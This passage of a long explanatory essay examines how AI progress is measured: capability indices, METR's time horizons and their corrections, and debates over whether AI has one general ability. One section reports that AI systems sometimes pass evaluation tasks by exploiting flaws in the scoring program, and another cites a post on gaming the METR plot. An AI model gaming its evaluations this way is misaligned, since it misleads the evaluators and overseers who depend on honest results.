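As a simplified example, suppose one benchmark implies a capability of 1 for a model and another implies 2. Weighting them equally gives an estimate of 1.5. Splitting the second benchmark in two raises the estimate to (1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1.67. That increase is equivalent to more than three months of progress, even though the model's answers haven't changed. Ordinary item response theory avoids this problem because each question counts once, whatever test it belongs to. It would also show whether two models with the same average had solved the same questions.

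### The case for a simple model

Ho and colleagues used average scores because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions. Using only the benchmarks that do would have left fewer tests and a narrower range of difficulty, and they needed a wide range to follow progress over several years. They recommend switching to individual questions once there is enough data. Until then, users who distrust the selection of benchmarks can drop some or change their weights, as long as the remaining benchmarks have enough models in common to link them.

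Ho and colleagues defend the single capability score in a similar way. They accept that no single number fully describes a model, but hardly anyone had tried to combine so many benchmarks, so they started with the simplest version to see whether it was informative. The score needs no new tests and no human votes, unlike leaderboards on which people choose between two models' answers. It also doesn't assume any link between capability and time, compute or the length of tasks. On Epoch AI's page about the paper, they call it "just an early attempt".

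Their strongest evidence for the method is its predictions of scores left out of the fit, because those predictions could have failed. The results show that one number per model captures much of what benchmarks measure, which is enough to join a saturated test to its replacement. The match they note between the method's rankings and users' experience is weaker evidence, because most rankings would put GPT-5 above GPT-4. The match is also less close for the size of the steps between models, as the disagreement over GPT-3 shows. Their estimate of algorithmic progress is consistent with earlier ones, but its range is so wide that it could hardly conflict with them.

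## Measuring AI by the length of human tasks

Ho and colleagues could only explain a score on their scale by comparing it with familiar models. METR avoids this problem by using units of time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system's success rate is 50%. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon.

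Human working time has a true zero, so horizons can grow exponentially in the strict sense, though a system with twice the horizon may not be twice as capable. People who have never seen the tasks can also understand the unit. Anyone who has managed programmers has some idea of what a programmer can do in an afternoon. Horizons also have no equivalent of a 100% score, because testers can keep adding longer tasks.

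METR also had evidence that a task's length affects how well AI systems do it. AI agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to carry out long sequences of them. If so, they should fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR found that the time people needed for a task strongly predicted whether agents succeeded at it.

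### How METR takes a reading

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set of tasks used for the measure from 170 to 228, calling the new version Time Horizon 1.1. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and range from a second's work to more than 20 hours. Each has clear instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail.

METR hires people with about five years' relevant experience on average to attempt the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, an expert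 usually estimates its length.

An AI system then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Epoch AI uses the same logistic curve for the ECI, but with a benchmark's estimated difficulty in place of the logarithm of human time. A computer finds the h and β that best match the system's results, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones.

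Suppose an invented system has h = 2 hours and β = 1. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 11% |

The system's 50% horizon is 2 hours, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. With a flatter curve (β = 0.5), the 50% horizon would still be 2 hours, but the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

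A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works on them. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, METR examined the model's results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

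METR also restricts what counts as a long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

### The record from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

The table compares METR's estimates on the original task set with those on Time Horizon 1.1. All horizons are in minutes, and the 95% intervals are for the newer estimates.

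| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

These values all predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which has a horizon of at least 16 hours.

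METR first reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That long-run figure stayed at 196 days with the new tasks, partly because METR had to keep the old values for the earliest models. But the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on the original tasks to 131 on the new ones, with an interval of 107 to 161, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 in a year if it doubles every 196 days, about 7 if it doubles every 131 days, and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

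Part of the apparent acceleration therefore comes from the change of tasks. The new set lowered the estimate for GPT-4 by 35% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, which had smaller effects. On the original tasks, the new software lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 minutes to 270 and raised the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164.

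The growth itself is harder to attribute to the method, because METR's calculation, like the ECI's, doesn't use release dates. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date. It also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of a slowdown.

### How much depends on the analysis

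The March 2026 correction concerned the slope β. METR's software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR (2026) explains that this raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so the mistake also exaggerated the growth in horizons.

Other choices can shift the results further, especially for Claude Opus 4.6, which was close to the upper limit of the task set. The table gives the model's 50% horizon under several of the alternatives in METR's note.

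| Analysis | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

Counting the short tasks as successes improves the model's record but lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter, to 9 hours. This happens because AI systems occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such a failure almost no probability, so fitting it flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve is steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

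Human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the most capable models. To estimate the effect, METR added artificial errors to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to times with no errors. It estimates that removing the errors would lower the horizons by between 0 and 60%.

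The gap between public and private tasks shows how much a few long tasks matter. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post by shash42 from December 2025, had warned that a model could raise its horizon by getting the tasks of 8 hours or more right, through luck or overfitting (tuning to the particular test). Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four public machine-learning tasks, with success on one rising from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the result mostly reflects how few tasks there are.

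These alternatives stay within METR's confidence intervals, which often run from half the estimate to double it. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. But the adjustments do not affect all models equally. Errors in human times made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so correcting them would lower the latest points, leave most of the earlier ones in place, and reduce the estimated recent growth rate.

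### When longer tasks are hardly harder

METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 would then increase difficulty as much as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the length by ten. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 AI systems. Their data included the length of each of the 228 tasks. Experts had set 29% of these lengths because METR had no valid human times for those tasks.

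Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, allow the relationship between human time and difficulty to be curved. They use the same curve for all 26 systems and estimate it from the combined results. Their fuller model also uses item response theory to estimate a separate difficulty for each task. Human time predicts a task's difficulty but doesn't fully determine it, and tasks from the same family can be harder or easier as a group.

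Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. An AI system that can do half the 4-minute tasks therefore needs only a little more ability to do half the 15-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

To check whether the bend was more than a quirk of the data, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They compared their predictions with those of a version of METR's method that gives every system the same slope. METR had already found that this version predicted better than its standard one. They used four measures of accuracy, two for the predicted chances of success and two for the horizons near 50% and 80%, and weighted the tasks in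 three ways. Both of their models had a better average score than METR's version on all twelve combinations.

Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to rule out chance, and for the strongest systems the competing curves were almost identical. The reanalysis therefore changes the interpretation of the early record more than the scores of recent models. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth.

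They also found that AI systems are more consistent on a given task than METR's curve implies. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Running a system on the same task eight times therefore provides much less information than running it on eight different tasks.

In another test, Nguyen and Fithian used ability scores from their fuller model instead of time horizons, and rescaled them to resemble minutes. The rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than the horizons from their own model did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may be estimating general ability on these tasks, even where its estimates are less accurate as lengths of time. Such an ability score is closer to the ECI, and lacks the plain meaning that made human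 time an attractive measure.

### A checklist for the measure

Construct validity is the question of whether a measure captures the thing that people take it to measure. A horizon could be a precise summary of METR's 228 tasks and still be a poor guide to software skill. Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any scale that expresses AI ability in an outside unit:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
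2. Are one number for each task's difficulty and one for each system's ability enough to describe the results?
3. Does the outside unit mean the same thing on every task, and have testers measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict how hard the tasks are for AI systems?
5. Do equal steps in the unit correspond to equal steps in difficulty?

Nguyen and Fithian assume that the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes and examine only the last two questions. On METR's software tasks, the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty well overall, but poorly for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes. Multiplying the time by a given factor therefore does not increase difficulty by the same amount across the whole range.

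Human task times are less well measured than the method assumes. METR had successful human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks it rated at 8 hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. Tasks this long matter most for measuring the leading models. METR's calculation also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, although their failures are evidence about its difficulty.

### Beyond the longest tasks

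METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people 8 hours or less, and that it would have to build longer ones. Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours and few above 16. Since May 2026, METR's chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The figure for Claude Mythos Preview is therefore better read as a lower limit than as the next point on the trend line.

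Cheating makes the upper end even less certain. An AI system sometimes passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR searches for such attempts automatically and by hand, and reviewers decide how to score them. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. The highest value is nine times as long as the longest task in the set and about 24 times the lowest. At the growth rate METR measured from 2023 onwards, the horizon would take more than a year and a half to grow from the lowest value to the highest. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

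The decision matters so much because the test lacks longer tasks that would constrain the curve. A model that fails most 100-hour tasks can't have a 270-hour horizon, but nobody can observe those failures if the test stops at 30 hours. Adding longer tasks would help, though they are expensive to time. Difficulty also might not keep rising steadily with the logarithm of time beyond the present range, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must.

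METR released a new version of the plot on 20 November 2026. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, states that the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

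Models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that AI will spread slowly, welcomed the more creative tests and told reporters that the failures on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

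### Time horizons outside software

METR does not claim that a system with a two-hour horizon can do any two hours of intellectual work. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even for programming, it compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner. Agents also did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

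In some fields, the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to measure horizons for understanding videos, where the correlation was low enough for METR to question whether the measure was sound. They also cite Mertens and co-authors, who found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of labour-market tasks.

A weak link between task length and success makes a horizon unstable as well as hard to interpret. In the invented example above, where β = 1, a system that improves its odds of success by 10% on every task also lengthens its horizon by 10%. If β were only 0.1, the same improvement would multiply the horizon by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, so a large jump in the horizon could reflect a small change in what the system can do.

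OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In October, the agents still failed more than half the time on tasks much shorter than the 12-hour horizon that METR had given Claude Opus 4.6 in the spring.

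In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. He blames the use of tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over ordinary work.

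A rough calculation with METR's formula suggests that the horizon's growth depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If the tasks in OpenAI's two groups take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That rate is close to METR's, though the horizons are much shorter. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Both 80% values are far below the lengths of the tasks in the data, and the curve is fitted to only two groups, so the calculation is only an illustration. But it shows how Naam could find slow progress at 80% in a period when success on the longer tasks more than doubled.

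OpenAI's tasks also differ from METR's in subject matter, so the comparison can't separate the effect of subject matter from that of messiness. Within OpenAI's research, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. A single horizon for AI research would average over all three.

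## Whether AI has one general ability or many

Plotting AI progress as a single line means describing each system with one number, which relies on systems differing mainly along one dimension. If the system that is best at one kind of work is usually best at the others too, an average over different kinds of work loses little information.

Under the ECI's formula, for example, the model with the higher capability score should do better on every benchmark, apart from noise. If model A reliably beats model B at coding and B reliably beats A at mathematics, no pair of capability scores can reproduce both results. The dispute is over how common such reversals are and how much they matter.

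### Scores that rise together

Psychologists have argued about the same question in people for more than a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores, and that factors calculated from separate sets of tests correlate above 0.95. Critics accept the correlations but doubt that a single ability causes them. In 1916 Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap, even if there is no general ability.

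AI benchmarks show a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Some of this agreement comes from comparing models released years apart, since almost any benchmark would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2.

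Researchers often use principal component analysis (PCA) to look for a common factor in benchmark scores. The first component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. If two benchmarks have equal spread and a positive correlation r, the first component is their sum and the second is their difference. The first then accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation, or 90% when r is 0.8.

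In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied PCA to the scores behind the ECI. He used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated the missing scores from similar cases. The first component accounted for about half the variation. Its 12 largest weights were all positive and ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, so the component resembles an ordinary average. Estimating missing scores this way may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

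Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, but he had complete data for only 19 models on five benchmarks. With so few benchmarks, separate abilities were less likely to show up. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below it. The first component still accounted for 77%. Models that were above the line on one benchmark therefore tended to be above it on the others, which the general upward trend can't explain.

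### Two explanations for the same scores

Burnham describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would rise together. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

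AI's history has examples of both narrow and general ability. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models, which developers trained only to predict the next piece of text, outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

The difference matters to a forecaster because, in the contingent world, scores keep rising in every area only while developers keep paying for progress in each one, and models improve little at tasks nobody has prepared them for. Burnham suggests testing models on something unlike their training data and checking whether the results correlate with the general component. But outsiders don't know what that data contains, so they can't tell which tasks would be unfamiliar.

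He found some weak evidence for the contingent world in his second component, which gave positive weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to visual tasks and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, the component was only slightly larger than one that random data would produce.

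### Uneven ability profiles

A model has an uneven ability profile if its strengths and weaknesses differ from what its overall score predicts. Krakauer looked for such profiles by removing the first component from the scores and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks were then negatively correlated, and the average correlation was −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation that the general factor had hidden.

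The negative average is weak evidence of specialisation, because the method almost guarantees a negative average. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so each model's remainders add up to about zero. A model that is above its general level on one benchmark must be below it on others. If five remainders have equal spread and always sum to zero, their average correlation is exactly −0.25, whatever the models are like.

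The correlation between remainders was 0.59 for MATH (competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (science), and 0.53 for GSM8K (school arithmetic) and HumanEval (short programs). Both are far above −0.25, so these pairs may measure two distinct groups of skills. Krakauer also found signs that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from just four models.

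*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used much more data, analysing answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. It compared six theories of how the answers are related. In one, a single general ability explains everything the benchmarks have in common. Another gives each benchmark its own unrelated ability. A third, called a bifactor model, combines a general ability with a separate one for each benchmark.

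Hardy and colleagues measured how well each theory distinguished right answers from wrong ones in data not used to fit it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The theory of a single general ability scored 0.90 and the bifactor model scored 0.95. The theory of unrelated abilities also scored 0.95, but it was the worst at explaining the correlations between questions. The researchers therefore reject both extremes and prefer the bifactor model.

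They also estimated how a model's size and training affect each ability. The table shows some of the results, in the units of their statistical model.

| Change | General ability | Instruction-following | Multi-step reasoning about stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many parameters | +1.05 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Tuning to follow instructions | −0.22 | +1.82 | −1.03 |

The last two columns show what is specific to the benchmark after removing general ability. Larger models were better in general, but no better at following instructions than their general ability predicted. Tuning had the opposite pattern. Two developers could therefore achieve similar average scores with models that have different strengths. The −1.03 is less certain than the other large effects because it varied considerably when Hardy and colleagues repeated the analysis with different questions. Many of the 4,000 models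 are modified versions of a few originals, and they tried to correct for this.

### Extra gains on hard problems

Profiles can also be uneven across levels of difficulty. One model might solve almost every easy problem but few hard ones, while another with the same average misses some easy problems and solves more hard ones. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether recent models had changed in this way or had simply become better overall.

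They began with METR's tasks and calculated how fast success rates rose before and after September 2024, when the first reasoning model appeared. They then calculated how fast success rates would have risen if a single ability were improving. The table gives these rates of increase in percentage points per year.

| Human time for the task | Before | After | After, as predicted from one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
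| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1–4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4–15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15–60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1–4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

The fastest progress moved from tasks of 1–4 minutes to tasks of 15–60 minutes. A single rising ability would produce the same shift, because success rates change fastest around 50% and harder tasks reach that level as ability rises. The shift alone therefore doesn't show that newer models have a special talent for harder work. However, tasks of 1–4 minutes improved about half as fast as expected from a single ability, and tasks of more than four hours improved faster than expected.

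METR's data can't show whether the models themselves caused the extra gain on the longest tasks, because developers almost always run newer models with newer agent software. Meng and colleagues therefore used LiveCodeBench, in which models solve programming-contest problems without agent software. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which people had labelled easy, medium or hard.

They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone, then used that estimate to predict its results on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 exceeded their predicted performance on the hard problems by 0.40 logits (units of the natural logarithm of the odds), which multiplies the odds of success by about 1.5. An increase of that size would raise a success rate of 18% to about 25%. The 95% interval, which allows for the choice of problems, runs from 0.16 to 0.67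 logits.

The estimate assumes that hard problems separate strong models from weak ones as sharply as other problems do. Meng and colleagues consider this assumption cautious, and the effect would disappear only if hard problems separated the models about a fifth more sharply. The estimate is more sensitive to the choice of models. Before a small correction for bias, it was 0.45 logits with all the models and 0.15 without OpenAI's. When Meng and colleagues allowed for the choice of model families, the interval around the estimate included zero. They claim the effect only for competitive programming.

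### Other kinds of AI, and people

Most of the models in these studies are alike, because developers build them from similar neural networks, train them on overlapping text and try to improve on the same benchmarks. A common factor describes how models within such a group differ, and it may not hold for a system outside it. For example, a single value of C could not describe AlphaGo, which would score very high at Go and very low at everything else.

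Researchers have not agreed on how many factors underlie differences in language models' performance. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from that year that found only one. It adds that AI systems may need a different range of tests from people, just as children need different tests from adults.

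People and language models are hard to place on one scale. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, combines AI results with those of nine groups of people, ranging from average people to committees of experts. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in tests like ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on science questions like those in GPQA, while many AI models do the opposite. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%, skilled people without specialist training scored 22% and the best model scored 94.6%.

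To solve this, the lab models each test-taker as having four abilities, which it calls fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering (mainly older tests). This predicted left-out scores much better than a single ability did. In August 2026 the best models were probably ahead of every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but behind the experts in fluid intelligence.

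These four abilities depend on the researchers' assumptions as well as the data. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs of the calculation produced different sets of abilities until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

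### How the choice of tests tilts the scale

The mix of benchmarks determines which abilities count most in a general score. Suppose model A scores 80% on a coding test and 50% on a reasoning test, while model B scores 60% and 76%. B has the higher average, by 68 to 65. If someone adds a second coding test with the same results, A leads by 70 to about 65. A second reasoning test would instead extend B's lead.

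Krakauer observed a small tilt of this kind. He added models to his analysis in order of release and measured how far each one turned the direction of the first component. With four benchmarks, no model turned it by more than 0.57 degrees. When he included GPQA Diamond, a more demanding science test, as a fifth benchmark, adding DeepSeek V3 turned it by 6.4 degrees. The new test showed differences between models that the other four did not.

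Benchmark designers also respond to the models of their time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability*, calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models". If developers concentrate on coding agents and designers write more tests for them, a general index will increasingly measure that skill. The same score could then represent a different mix of abilities in 2026 than in 2023.

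### Which comparisons a single number can support

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated a single measure of quality to calculate how fast prices were falling for AI models of equal capability. The estimate used 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks and a formula similar to the ECI's. The resulting measure had a rank correlation of 0.930 with the ECI across 504 models. Both scales use scores that Epoch AI collected, so the match is better evidence about the methods than about whether either scale captures general ability.

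In a stricter test, Zhu used models' answers to individual questions on five benchmarks to fit a separate ability scale to each benchmark. The median rank correlation between these scales and the general scale was 0.728, but for chess puzzles it was only 0.098. Zhu attributes the two weakest results to technical problems, since one benchmark covered models of similar ability and the other had only eleven usable questions. Even so, these results give no reason to trust the general scale as a guide to every skill.

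Zhu also wanted to know whether capability has one dimension or several, but left the question open because too few models had been tested on the same benchmarks.

The distances between models' capability scores can change even when the ranking is stable. Zhu removed six benchmarks whose results suggested that models might have seen the questions in training. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.998 with the old one, but the estimated effect of extra capability on price fell by about half. It fell by only about a quarter under the method Zhu had chosen in advance to allow for uncertainty in the capability scores.

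A single number is a fair summary for comparing general-purpose language models released well apart in time on a broad mix of tests. It is less reliable for comparing models of similar ability. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by general ability instead of their leaderboard average, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.86, but only one model from the original top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A company choosing between two leading models for a particular job would learn more from tests of that job.

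A single number fails most clearly when it is used to compare AI with people, and many forecasts depend on that comparison. Muehlhauser wanted a level on the scale that would reliably imply that human-level AI had arrived. If models surpass experts in scientific knowledge years before they surpass them at abstract puzzles, no single level can mark human-level AI unless the forecaster first decides which abilities count.

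## Whether AI progress can be measured or only ranked

A forecaster who has decided which abilities count may be able to rank AI systems on them reliably without knowing how far apart the systems are. Gregory Lewis, writing as a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that current measures of AI capability put systems in roughly the right order, but that the gaps between scores don't measure how much more capable one system is than another. If he is right, forecasters can't use these measures to tell whether progress is speeding up.

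A tester infers from a test score how well someone answers a certain kind of question, and from that how good they are at the subject. Both inferences can be only loosely reliable and still put people in the right order. A pupil with six right answers out of ten is probably better at maths than one with four, but few people would call the first pupil 50% better. To tell how much better one pupil is than another, both inferences must be almost exact. Lewis accepts that they are in sprinting, where someone who runs 100 metres in 20 seconds is about half as fast as a professional. He considers football more typical. Running speed can be measured on a ratio scale and helps a player, but footballing ability doesn't rise in proportion to it.

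The psychologist Joel Michell had already made this objection to his own field. He argued that psychologists take it for granted that traits such as intelligence are quantities. The equal steps on their scales, he said, come from the statistical models they choose. In traditional IQ tests, for example, testers rank people by their total scores, then assign numbers so that the results follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because testers built the scale that way. Lewis thinks the ECI has the same weakness.

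### The same progress on two scales

The capability score behind the ECI has risen in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizon has risen exponentially. Ho and colleagues compared the two measures on models that had both, and fitted the formula

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58).

GPT-4's score of 1.60 gives a horizon of just under 4 minutes, and GPT-5's score of 2.65 gives about 3 hours. The best models' scores rise by 0.55 a year, which multiplies the horizon annually by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6. The table starts from GPT-4's score and adds 0.55 each year.

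| Year | C | Yearly gain in C | Horizon | Yearly gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | – | 3.8 minutes | – |
| 1 | 2.15 | 0.55 | 29 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 3.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.55 | 28 hours | 24 hours |

The same models show steady progress when plotted by C and explosive growth when plotted by horizon. Their order is the same on both plots because the formula preserves it. To choose between the plots, a forecaster needs a reason to think that equal steps on one of the scales are equal steps in capability.

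Epoch AI writes in its FAQ that a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, may not rise linearly with the index.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

Lewis tests whether the time horizon could be the true scale by comparing two models that Anthropic released about three months apart. He puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.6 at 719. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, one upgrade would have been a larger advance than all the AI research before it.

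METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and at 80% reliability the same upgrade was only 40% as large as everything before it. But the argument doesn't depend on that model. Lewis finds that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than everything before Opus 4.1, at both 50% and 80% reliability. Any quantity that doubles every six months gains more in the latest seven months than in all the time before them. Common caveats about the horizon don't change this either. For example, dividing every horizon by ten because real work is messier than METR's tasks also divides the gaps by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

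The increase from 293 to 719 minutes is less surprising when measured on the index. Under the formula of Ho and colleagues, it requires a gain of 0.24 units of capability, which is about five months of ordinary progress and less than a quarter of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

This doesn't prove that the horizon is the wrong scale, because ordinary quantities can grow this way. A doubling population of bacteria, for example, gains more in its latest doubling than in all the earlier ones combined. The argument works only because people are confident that the step from no AI to Opus 4.5 was larger than the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6. They can therefore rank some of the gaps between systems as well as the systems themselves.

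Lewis accepts this and compares it to judging how democratic countries are. Most people would agree that the gap between the United States and North Korea is larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States. He also accepts that capability is closer to a linear function of the ECI than of the ECI raised to the 250th power. Such judgements can rule out absurd scales, but they are too rough to show whether the pace of progress rose by half or doubled.

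### Why human time might grow exponentially

Lewis suggests that the exponential curve comes mainly from the way people work. On his account, the time a task takes is roughly proportional to

10^(difficulty − ability).

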